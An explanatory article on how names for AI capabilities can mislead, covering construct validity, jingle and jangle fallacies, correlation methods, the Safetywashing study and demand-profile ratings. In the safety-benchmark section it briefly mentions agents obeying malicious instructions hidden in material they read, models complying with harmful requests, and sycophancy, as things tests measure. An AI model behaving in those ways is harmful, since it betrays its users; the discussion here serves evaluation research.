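# Terms for AI capabilities and how they mislead

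## How the name of an ability can mislead

Many terms for AI capabilities, such as reasoning, common sense, creativity and intelligence, come from human psychology. People now apply them mostly to large language models, programs that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. According to Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, listeners who hear such a program called a good reasoner understand the word as they would if it described a person. They therefore expect the program to have related abilities, beyond solving the problems it has already solved. A person known for sharp reasoning can probably follow both legal and mathematical arguments, and probably has a decent memory too. Whether the same is true of a program is an empirical question that the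 choice of word does not settle.

Psychologists had this problem long before language models existed, when they began testing people for qualities that nobody can see. Much of the vocabulary they developed also applies to language models.

### From a word to a score and back

A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from behaviour. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety and reasoning are both constructs. A measure is a test or procedure whose scores researchers take to show how much of a construct someone or something has. Some methodologists use the word more strictly. *Construct Validation in Organizational Behavior Research* (Edwards, 2003) applies it only to the recorded score, not to the questionnaire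 that produced it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure's scores reflect the construct the measure is named after. According to Edwards, it is a property of a measure paired with a construct, not of the measure alone. For example, a vocabulary quiz may be a good measure of how many words a pupil knows but a poor measure of how clever the pupil is.

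Cronbach and Meehl use an invented example to show how naming what a test measures creates a need for more evidence. Suppose scores on test X correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation needs no interpretation until a researcher claims that test X measures "anxiety proneness". Someone could then object that the test may instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat over exams. The original correlation has not changed, but the researcher now needs other evidence to defend the name. In the example, X also correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near absence of a link with career aims makes the ambition interpretation less plausible, because that interpretation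 predicts one.

AI researchers go through the same steps, usually faster. They choose a word, define it, write or collect test items, compute a score, and then make a claim that uses the word. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines these steps for GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics. GSM8K's developers start with the word "reasoning" and define their target as informal reasoning with basic arithmetic. The items are grade-school word problems with short answers, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one. A high score shows that a model can answer such problems correctly, and Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid benchmark for that. They are more doubtful about treating the score as evidence of logical reasoning in general. GSM8K's developers attribute the difficulty of the problems to a mixture of reading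 comprehension and logical reasoning, which the score does not separate. Models also do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that some of them were trained on the originals.

Many language-model benchmarks lack a widely agreed definition of what they measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts code 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent came with a definition, but the experts considered nearly half of those definitions contested, so about four benchmarks in ten had one that was widely agreed. Just over half offered any evidence of construct validity. These figures are rough, because experts who coded the same articles agreed only moderately (.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the coding error would have to be very large for the share with agreed definitions to be reassuringly high.

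Part of the explanation is historical. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces modern benchmarking to a scheme of shared tasks that DARPA, the US defence research agency, established as the norm in AI research. Benchmarks first helped officials decide what to fund. Later they became the main way to justify a new method, which had to beat the best previous score. A benchmark's name matters little when the results are used only to pick the best program, but it matters a good deal once people use them to say what that program can do.

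### The jingle and jangle fallacies

Psychologists describe two mistakes that come from relying on names alone. The jingle fallacy is inferring that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is inferring that two things differ because their names differ.

Modern sources disagree about who coined "jingle" and "jangle". *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) credits the psychologist Edward Thorndike with "jingle" in 1904 and Truman Kelley with "jangle" in 1927. *Fifty psychological and psychiatric terms to avoid* (Lilienfeld, Sauvigné and colleagues, 2015) cites Kelley and some later authors for both terms, but not Thorndike. Kelley's own book, *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), attributes "jingle" to a Professor Aikins, whom Thorndike had quoted, and presents "jangle" as Kelley's addition. So "jingle"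 seems to be Aikins's term, though it reached the literature on measurement through Thorndike.

Kelley's jingle example, "college student", comes from Thorndike. The term covers full-time and part-time students, residents and people on extension courses, first-years and graduates. It sounds the same every time, so people come to treat it as one concept.

Kelley's example of the jangle was "intelligence" and "achievement". Schools in the 1920s tested children for both, and teachers spoke of them as different things, but Kelley estimated that at least 90 per cent of what the two kinds of test measured was the same. Kelley was criticizing the accomplishment quotient, a popular figure that divided a child's achievement age by their mental age and was supposed to show which children were working below their ability. Kelley called it "a sheer absurdity" to classify a whole school grade by the difference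 between the two traits. Whether tests of language models overlap in a similar way is a separate question.

A little algebra shows why. In classical measurement theory, which Edwards sets out, a score X is a true score T plus a random error e. Subtract one test score from another and whatever the true scores have in common cancels, while the errors do not:

V(X₁ − X₂) = V(T₁ − T₂) + V(e₁) + V(e₂)

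Here V is the variance, the spread of a quantity across pupils. Suppose two good tests each have a total variance of 1, of which only 0.1 is error, and their true scores correlate at .9. These numbers are illustrative, not Kelley's. The true difference then has a variance of 0.18, and the errors together contribute 0.20. More than half of the variance in the measured gap between a child's intelligence and achievement is therefore error, so a teacher who acts on such a gap is often responding to measurement error.

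Later authors tend to describe both fallacies as errors of labelling. Lilienfeld and colleagues define the jingle fallacy as referring to different constructs by the same name. This definition is a little too strict, because a shared label can be harmless. A registrar can file everyone under "college student" without error, but it is a mistake to conclude that college students often drop out from the finding that extension students do. Kelley likewise allows that achievement and intelligence differ by "a modicum", and sees nothing wrong with using two words when that small difference is the point at issue. The fallacy is drawing a conclusion from the name alone, so a shared or separate name does not prove that anyone has made a mistake, and renaming things is not always the remedy. Statistical methods can help check whether a conclusion rests only on the name.

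### A small example: "attention"

In psychology, attention is the ability to control limited mental resources flexibly, which is roughly the definition in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020). For example, a person at a noisy party follows one conversation and loses the others. Researchers study attention alongside awareness and vigilance.

In a language model, attention is a weighting operation. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes a token, it compares a list of numbers for that token with a list for each token it can draw on, usually itself and those before it, and each comparison produces a score. The model takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about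 .67, .24 and .09. The model then uses these weights to average another list of numbers for each token, and passes the result to its next stage.

The organisers of *All Things Attention*, a workshop at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describe the technique as inspired by human attention. There is a real likeness, since the weights add up to one, so more weight on one token means less on the rest. But the abstract of a talk at the workshop, *Attention as Interpretable Information Processing in Machine Learning Systems*, points out that human attention exists because resources are limited, and that machine-learning systems do not necessarily share those limits. The standard form of the technique saves no computation, because it calculates a weight for every available token, including those that end up counting for almost nothing.

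None of this makes "attention" a bad name. Someone commits the jingle fallacy by reasoning that attention in people goes with awareness, that the model attends to a word, and that the model is therefore aware of the word. The same fallacy can lead someone to expect a human weakness in the model, by reasoning that because people's attention flags over a long document, a model with "attention" must lose track too. Perhaps it does, but the name is no evidence either way, and one would have to test the model on long documents to find out.

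### Ambiguity, vagueness and metaphor

Many capability words have several distinct meanings, but using an ambiguous word is not in itself a fallacy. *Rigor in AI* (2025) notes that researchers use "hallucination" for different kinds of model error, all far from the ordinary sense, which requires an ability to perceive or feel. This doesn't mislead a reader who knows which meaning is intended. The fallacy occurs when an argument starts with one meaning and finishes with another. Logicians knew of this pattern well before Thorndike, and Mill discusses it in *A System of Logic* as the fallacy of the ambiguous middle term. The jingle fallacy is a similar error in measurement, where the two meanings are often two different tests.

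A vague word, such as "tall", may have a single meaning but no sharp boundary. Lilienfeld and colleagues say that most psychological concepts are vague in this way. They call them open concepts, which have fuzzy boundaries and a list of indicators that researchers can always extend. Two people may disagree about whether a borderline performance counts as creative without either confusing one thing with another.

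Someone who uses a metaphor claims a likeness in only some respects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) compares two metaphors for GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Calling it a "library" draws attention to its dependence on what people have already written, while calling it a "junior scientist" suggests understanding, initiative and a commitment to the norms of science. The second metaphor is riskier because, although no reader would assume that GPT-4 has a library's shelves, a reader could easily assume that it has a scientist's initiative and then reason from that assumption.

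### Results and processes

Even when everyone uses a capability word carefully, it can have either of two senses. In the result sense, a system has the capability if it reliably gets the right outcomes. In the process sense, it must also produce those outcomes in a certain way.

The best-known illustration comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in a 1984 conference address, *The threats to computing science*. Alan Turing had looked for criteria to settle whether machines can think, a question Dijkstra considered "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". Submarines swim if swimming means moving through water under one's own power, but not if it requires strokes of the limbs or body, and the choice of definition doesn't change how fast they travel or how deep they dive. Dijkstra was dismissing the question, though people sometimes quote the line as if he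 were granting that machines think. In another talk, *Computing Science*, he complained of the "rampant anthropomorphism" of the field's early years.

Whether submarines "swim" is more or less a matter of words, because engineers know how they move and nobody predicts their behaviour from the verb. For language models, the choice between the senses often matters, because the process behind an answer bears on what will happen next time. Freiesleben gives the example of the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, which continues with 21. A model may answer 21 because it worked out the rule or because it met this very sequence in its training text, but only a model that found the rule can be expected to cope with an unfamiliar sequence. Bean and colleagues hold that for many abilities the way a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right, and they offer "repeating memorised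 answers is not reasoning" as an example of a useful negative definition. This condition on the process rules out recall but does not require the model to work as a human brain does.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a stricter, causal account of validity, on which a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben argues that nobody has shown this for language models, so a strict follower of Borsboom might reserve capability words for humans. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, because people use such words about AI to describe, predict and evaluate what it does. This seems right, but it means that the words have to predict well. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, a combination that theories of human ability don't predict.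 A reader who hears that a model "reasons well" and assumes it has the working memory that usually accompanies good reasoning in humans would then be wrong about the model, even if all its answers were correct.

### Crediting too much and crediting too little

This can lead to two errors. Over-attribution means crediting a system with an ability that the evidence does not support. Unjust denial means denying that a system has an ability for reasons that would not count against a human or are irrelevant to the ability.

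In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", and warned that a programmer who does this "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) revived the complaint and extended it to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skill they hope to test. Programs beat the human score on some of these benchmarks, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. In Melanie Mitchell's view, the systems of 2021 were still far from the general ability that the word "reading" suggests. Models have improved enormously since then, but the scores did not support the headlines when they appeared.

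The jingle fallacy and the jangle fallacy can each lead people to credit an AI system with an ability it lacks or to deny that it has an ability it does have.

| | Over-attribution | Unjust denial |
|---|---|---|
| Jingle | A test is called "reading comprehension", so a model that passes it comprehends texts as a good human reader does. | Human "attention" flags over a long document, so a model's "attention" must flag too. |
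| Jangle | A model scores well on tests of "reasoning", "problem solving" and "analytical thinking", so it has three abilities, although the tests call for much the same skill. | People "reason" and models "match patterns", so the model cannot have done what a person does with the same problem. |

In the last case, denying the ability is sometimes justified. If a model passed a test only because the answers were in its training data, it would be right to withhold the word "reasoning", as a teacher would for a pupil who had seen the exam paper in advance. That reason is relevant to the ability and applies to humans and machines alike. "It only matches patterns" could also be a fair objection, if the person raising it can name something that reasoning achieves and pattern matching does not, and can show that the model fails at it. Otherwise the objection relies only on a difference in wording,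 which is the mistake Kelley found in teachers who contrasted a child's intelligence with the same child's achievement.

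## How to test whether two measures share more than a name

Scores provide some evidence of whether two tests measure the same ability, which names cannot settle. Psychologists usually check whether tests of the same construct agree with one another (convergent validity) and whether they agree more with one another than with tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out both requirements in 1959, and researchers now apply them to language models as well as people.

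### Convergent and discriminant validity

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, explains the method with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A researcher gives both to the same set of models, along with tests of something else, such as geography or history trivia, and calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. Models that are above average on MATH should tend to be above average on FrontierMath too. If they aren't, there is little reason to think the two benchmarks measure the same ability. The two mathematics tests should also correlate more strongly with each other than with the trivia tests. If every pair of tests correlates about equally, the results are evidence that some models do well on benchmarks generally, but not that there is a separate mathematical ability.

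A low correlation between tests with the same name may indicate a jingle fallacy, and a high correlation between tests with different names may indicate a jangle fallacy. Results often fall in between. Psychologists use several tests of "attention control", and *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* compares an older set with a newer one. A statistical model with two correlated abilities, one for each set, fitted people's scores better than a model with a single ability, both the first and second time people took the tests. The two sets seem to measure partly different things, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

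### Correcting for unreliable tests

Observed correlations are usually too low, because every test score contains some random error. In the classical theory of the previous section, a score is a true score plus an error. If the errors on two tests are unrelated, they add nothing to what the tests have in common, but they do add to the spread of scores on each test, and that dilutes the correlation. Psychologists correct for this with each test's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from true scores:

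r(true) = r(observed) / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.72 and have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. Corrected for measurement error, their correlation is 0.72 divided by the square root of 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.85. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so the correction raises the estimated overlap from 52 per cent to 72 per cent. That is a large overlap, but it leaves more than a quarter of the true variance in each test unrelated to the other.

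The correction depends on the errors being unrelated, which is doubtful for many benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that 21 per cent of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a specific format that can itself be difficult for models. Two benchmarks that share such a format will correlate partly because the same models fail to follow it, and the correction then inflates a correlation that was already too high. Shared questions have a similar effect, and about 43 per cent of the benchmarks reused data from existing ones.

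### Relations with outside criteria

Even a high corrected correlation does not make two tests interchangeable. *Extrinsic Convergent Validity Evidence to Prevent Jingle and Jangle Fallacies* (Gonzalez, MacKinnon and Muniz, 2021) discusses a further check, extrinsic convergent validity. Two tests of the same construct should also relate in the same way to things outside both tests. For instance, scores on two reasoning benchmarks should predict about equally well which models can find the fault in a real program.

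Even when two tests correlate highly, it is worth checking whether they predict an outside criterion equally well, because they can differ widely. Suppose the tests correlate at 0.85, and the first correlates at 0.5 with the criterion. The second test's correlation with the criterion could then be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.88, so it could predict the criterion much better than the first test or not at all.

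Someone who tries enough criteria will eventually find one on which two tests differ, or one on which they agree. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, therefore recommends deriving hypotheses about particular criteria. The researcher picks criteria that should correlate equally with both tests if the tests share a name, and differently if they have different names. Blötner also proposes cutoffs for how similar the two overall patterns of correlation must be.

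### Why correlations across models mislead

Psychologists developed these methods for people, and they can go badly wrong with language models. Models differ enormously in their number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Here are invented scores for three small models and three large ones:

| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---:|---:|
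| Small 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Small 2 | 25 | 20 |
| Small 3 | 30 | 25 |
| Large 1 | 70 | 75 |
| Large 2 | 75 | 80 |
| Large 3 | 80 | 70 |

Across all six models the correlation between A and B is 0.96, but only because the large models beat the small ones on both tests. Within each size group it is −0.5, so among models of similar size, those that do better on A tend to do worse on B. The high overall figure is therefore not good evidence that A and B measure one ability. A school would also find a high correlation between spelling and the long jump if it tested six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds together. Correlating ranks instead of scores, as several of the studies below do, lowers the overall figure to 0.66 but leaves it misleadingly positive.

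The 0.96 is still useful for predicting whether a larger model will do better on both tests, but it doesn't show that the tests measure the same thing.

Kearns looked for this effect in real scores from a public leaderboard, which covered 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language questions. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each task's scores from model size and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains. Some of the remainder may come from other differences in training, since two models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of text.

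The thesis goes on to propose a statistical model that includes size from the start. An ordinary factor analysis explains many test scores by a few unobserved abilities plus an error for each test. Kearns lets size influence the abilities:

ability = effect of log(size) + whatever size does not explain

rescaled test score = weight × ability + error

Scores follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, because they cannot exceed 100 per cent and rarely fall far below chance on multiple-choice questions. The rescaling accounts for this curve.

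An ordinary factor analysis, without size or the S-shaped curve, produced one dominant ability that accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns's full model, which includes both, produced three sizeable abilities, at 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant ability was largely a stand-in for size, but the thesis's own results make this doubtful. A version with the curve but without size split the variance almost identically, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve seems to account for most of the difference.

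Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error on the best-scoring fifth of models was 1.16, against 1.47 for a rival method and 3.56 for size alone, but the improvement over the rival was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Kearns makes a good case for taking size into account, but a weaker one for this particular method.

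### What benchmark developers report

Most developers do not publish enough to support such checks. To find out what they do publish, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522. The expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark of what language models can do and reported how models scored. This procedure leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, including some influential ones.

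Only about four in ten of the benchmark papers discussed in the previous section had a widely agreed definition of the target ability, and 22 per cent had no definition. About 35 per cent compared the new benchmark with others of similar abilities, which is a first step towards showing convergent validity. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The correction for unreliability requires an estimate of the random error in a score.

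Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark developers. Developers should define the ability they want to measure and score any component skills separately. They should control for other skills the task requires, choose questions that represent the whole range of the ability, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should check whether models have already seen the questions in training, use proper statistics to compare models, and examine whether wrong answers come from lacking the ability. They should also justify the claim that the benchmark measures what its name says, partly by comparing it with existing tests. These recommendations are sensible, but Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to meet all of them, because developers sometimes have to make practical trade-offs.

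Validity checks can go wrong too, often because of ordinary programming errors. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined a common check in which researchers edit a benchmark's questions and see how the scores change. Scores should stay the same if only the layout is edited, but should usually change if the substance is. They ran this check on five safety benchmarks with two fairly small models, and recorded the faults they found in their own software.

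One model scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, because it preferred the stereotyped sentence almost every time and the software had marked that sentence as the correct answer. The score looked like near-perfect fairness. An error like that would also turn a positive correlation with another fairness test into a negative one. In another case, an edit to the answer labels never reached the part of the program that did the scoring, so the scores did not change, which a reader would naturally take as a sign of a robust benchmark. Li and colleagues introduced a further bug while fixing an earlier one.

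Some results were ambiguous even when the software worked. BBQ, another bias test, asks questions that a fair model should answer the same way whichever group the people described belong to. One model's score did not change at all when the groups changed, but its answers were only about as accurate as chance, so the model could have been fair or just guessing.

Li and colleagues propose six conditions that an audit should meet before anyone relies on it. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have qualified, because two of the conditions were still only proposals. The study therefore doesn't show whether the five benchmarks are valid, but it does give good reason to inspect individual answers as well as final figures, and to publish the mistakes found.

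### Safety tests that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) carried out the best-known search for a jangle among AI benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They asked whether benchmarks meant to measure safety measured something different from general capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, and they used it as each model's capability score. They arranged the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

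| What the benchmark is about | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Equal treatment of social groups | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite human-written tricks | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
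| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look much like more capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability, and that some areas of safety research might be a jangle, meaning a different name for the same thing, in this case capability.

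The strong negative correlations need a different reading. WMDP is a knowledge test with reversed scoring, so it also depends heavily on capability, but more capable models do worse. A developer therefore cannot improve a WMDP score just by training a more capable model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks assess a model's potential for harm, and a capable model may be able to do harm that a weak one cannot.

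One of their examples shows how a jangle can arise from the choice of formula. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives an answer 70 per cent confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, for which lower is better. In a simple case where a model always states the same confidence c and is right with probability p, the score is:

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

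Only the first term concerns calibration. The second shrinks as a model that is usually right becomes more accurate. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time but always states 85 per cent confidence is worse calibrated, yet it scores 0.0575, and lower is better. Across the chat models, calibration as measured by the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96. When Ren and colleagues used a measure based only on the first term, the correlation was 0.20.

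The other high correlations are harder to interpret because the models ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters, the same problem as in the six-model example. ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores correlated with the computing power used in training about as strongly as with capability, and Ren and colleagues did not compare models of similar size. This hardly affects their practical warning. If a larger model automatically scores higher on a "safety" test, a developer can advertise the gain without having done any safety work. But to show that truthfulness and general capability are the same thing under two names, one would need to know whether the scores still correlate among models of similar size and training.

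Later work on AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, has found a different problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models, released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents have done. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The three benchmarks ranked the models quite differently, though a developer might treat any of them as a measure of "agent safety". Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score but was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is too weak to complete the task.

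R-Judge's correlation with capability depended on how the test was scored. The average of a model's success with safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but success with the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. AgentHarm had better evidence of convergent validity. After adjustment for knowledge, it correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests when users try to trick them. The two tests should agree because both concern compliance with harmful requests, but the plausible range for the correlation was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

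Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed negatively related across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

These results suggest that "safety" has a jingle problem as well as a jangle problem, since several tests that share the word differ on which models are safe. They do not overturn the results of Ren and colleagues, who tested other benchmarks on older models.

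### Comparing the wording of tests

All these methods need many test-takers, which is expensive when comparing hundreds of tests. *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) compares the text of the tests instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Wulff and Mata made embeddings for 4,452 statements from personality questionnaires, then averaged them within each of 459 scales, which are groups of statements about one trait. They made separate embeddings for the names of the traits.

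They then searched for pairs of scales with similar names but dissimilar statements (possible jingles) and pairs with dissimilar names but similar statements (possible jangles). They found 340 possible jingles and 164 possible jangles. For instance, one "orderliness" scale contained statements about leaving a mess in one's room, while another contained statements about disliking routine. A "happiness" scale and a "forcefulness" scale were both largely about self-confidence.

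The totals depend on the cutoffs for similarity, which Wulff and Mata acknowledge are arbitrary. Only about 6 per cent of the jingle candidates had exactly the same name, and many of the jangle candidates arose because two questionnaires had borrowed the same statements. The method is best at producing a list of suspicious pairs for someone to examine. It does have some basis in how people answer. When the embedding model had not been trained on the relevant responses, its predictions of the correlations between scales correlated with the real figures at about 0.63 on average.

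That is well short of perfect, and similar wording is even weaker evidence for tests of ability. *What are we really measuring?* warns that even people's answers to questionnaires can group together because the statements use similar vocabulary, whatever the psychology behind them. In ability tests, you may learn very little from a question's wording about what it requires. "Multiply 12 by 11" and "Multiply 48,739 by 90,217" are almost the same sentence, but many people who can do the first in their heads cannot do the second. A puzzle about seating guests at a wedding and one about scheduling trains may share hardly a word but require the same chain of deductions. Catching such cases requires comparing what the questions demand, for instance with a demand profile, which rates how much of each of several abilities a question requires.

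## Reasoning as a label on tests

People use "reasoning" for benchmarks of school arithmetic, olympiad proofs, graduate-level chemistry and puzzles about moving discs between pegs. A model can score almost perfectly on one and fail another badly, so researchers have cited models of the same period both as evidence that AI can reason and as evidence that it can't. They disagree partly about what the word means and partly about what the tests require.

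### Four senses of "reasoning"

In the strictest sense, "reasoning" means valid deduction, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if every train on a line stops at York, and this train is on that line, then it stops at York. In a much wider sense, "reasoning" means drawing any conclusion from information. A doctor who concludes from a rash and a fever that a child has measles is reasoning in this wider sense, although another illness could have caused both symptoms.

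AI researchers often use "reasoning" to mean solving a problem in several steps. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* defines it this way, as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. Others mean transfer, the ability to handle problems unlike any the solver has practised. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) use this sense in *The Illusion of Thinking* when they ask whether models are capable of generalisable reasoning or rely on some form of pattern matching.

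Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A pupil who has drilled long division carries out many valid steps but may not know what to do when a problem looks different. The inference about the train takes a single step. The doctor's conclusion isn't valid in the logician's sense, but the same doctor may do well with a patient unlike any in the textbooks. So evidence that a model has one of these abilities isn't necessarily evidence that it has the others.

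### From a score to a verdict

The argument from a high score to "the model reasons" needs more premises than people usually state:

1. The model scored high on a test.
2. Nobody could do well on the test without reasoning, so recall, expert knowledge, lucky guesses or superficial clues do not explain the score.
3. A model that can reason its way through this test can also do so on other problems that require reasoning.
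4. So the model reasons.

The argument from a low score is its mirror image:

1. The model scored low on a test.
2. Anyone who can reason could do well on the test, so missing knowledge, the sheer length of the answers or faulty questions do not explain the score.
3. A model that can't reason its way through this test can't do so on other problems either, including easier ones.
4. So the model does not reason.

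The first argument requires reasoning to be necessary for a good score, and the second requires it to be sufficient. Few tests meet both conditions. A clever person who has never studied physics will fail a test of advanced physics, so a low score is weak evidence about reasoning. A model may pass an arithmetic test because the questions were in its training data, so a high score can also mislead. Models can also use superficial clues. Quanta Magazine reports that Melanie Mitchell and colleagues found that models could do very well this way on a carefully designed set of visual analogy puzzles.

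The third premise is doubtful in both arguments because some problems require much more reasoning than others. Most ten-year-olds would score zero on a mathematical olympiad, but nobody concludes that they cannot reason. Nobody would infer from a child's good marks in arithmetic that the child could win an olympiad medal, either.

The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives the example of a 14-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled, meaning that it trained the model on the outputs of a larger one. The model scores nearly 100 per cent on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scores 61.8 per cent on the easy half and 13.3 per cent on the hard half. Someone could argue that this model reasons or that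 it doesn't, depending on whether they had only the GSM8K score or only the score on the hard half of OlymMATH.

### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues try to measure how much reasoning models can manage, rather than ask whether they reason. They rate each test question on 18 scales, each for a different demand the question makes. Eleven of the scales are for cognitive abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds. Five are for kinds of knowledge. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, are for things that can make a question harder without calling for more ability. Atypicality is how unusual the question is, and volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. They also record separately how hard the answer is to guess.

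Each scale runs from 0, no demand, to "5+". The examples below paraphrase some of those in the instructions for raters.

| Level | Logical reasoning | Quantitative reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Name the capital of Austria | Name a common kind of pet |
| 1 | Say what day follows Monday | Say whether 7 apples are more than 5 |
| 2 | Complete a simple syllogism about whales | Take 20 per cent off a $50 shirt |
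| 3 | Combine three statements about reptiles, snakes and pets | Find when bacteria that double every half hour will pass 10,000 |
| 4 | Put seven albums in order under five conditions | Find the volume of a solid using calculus |
| 5+ | Find the fewest pieces that certain cuts make of a 2,019-sided polygon | Design a drug trial with several confounding variables |

A question can rate high on one scale and zero on another. In the best-known test of whether children understand false beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look rates level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

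In a 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate each question on each scale. For each rating, they gave the model a description of the levels, three examples of each level, and instructions to work through the question step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced almost 290,000 ratings. The set of ratings for one question is its demand profile, and the distribution of ratings across a benchmark's questions is the benchmark's profile.

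The next step is to estimate a model's abilities. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are studying. They work out how often the model succeeds at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. A simple version is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

where d is the demand level and s is how steeply success falls as the demand rises. The model's ability, a, is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Its average score on the 3,785 or so questions behind that estimate was 62 per cent. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the average would fall below 40 per cent, but the estimated ability would hardly change, because it depends on the success rate at each level. The estimate also uses only one model's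 results. The methods in the previous section, which correlate scores across many models, can give a different answer whenever someone adds new models.

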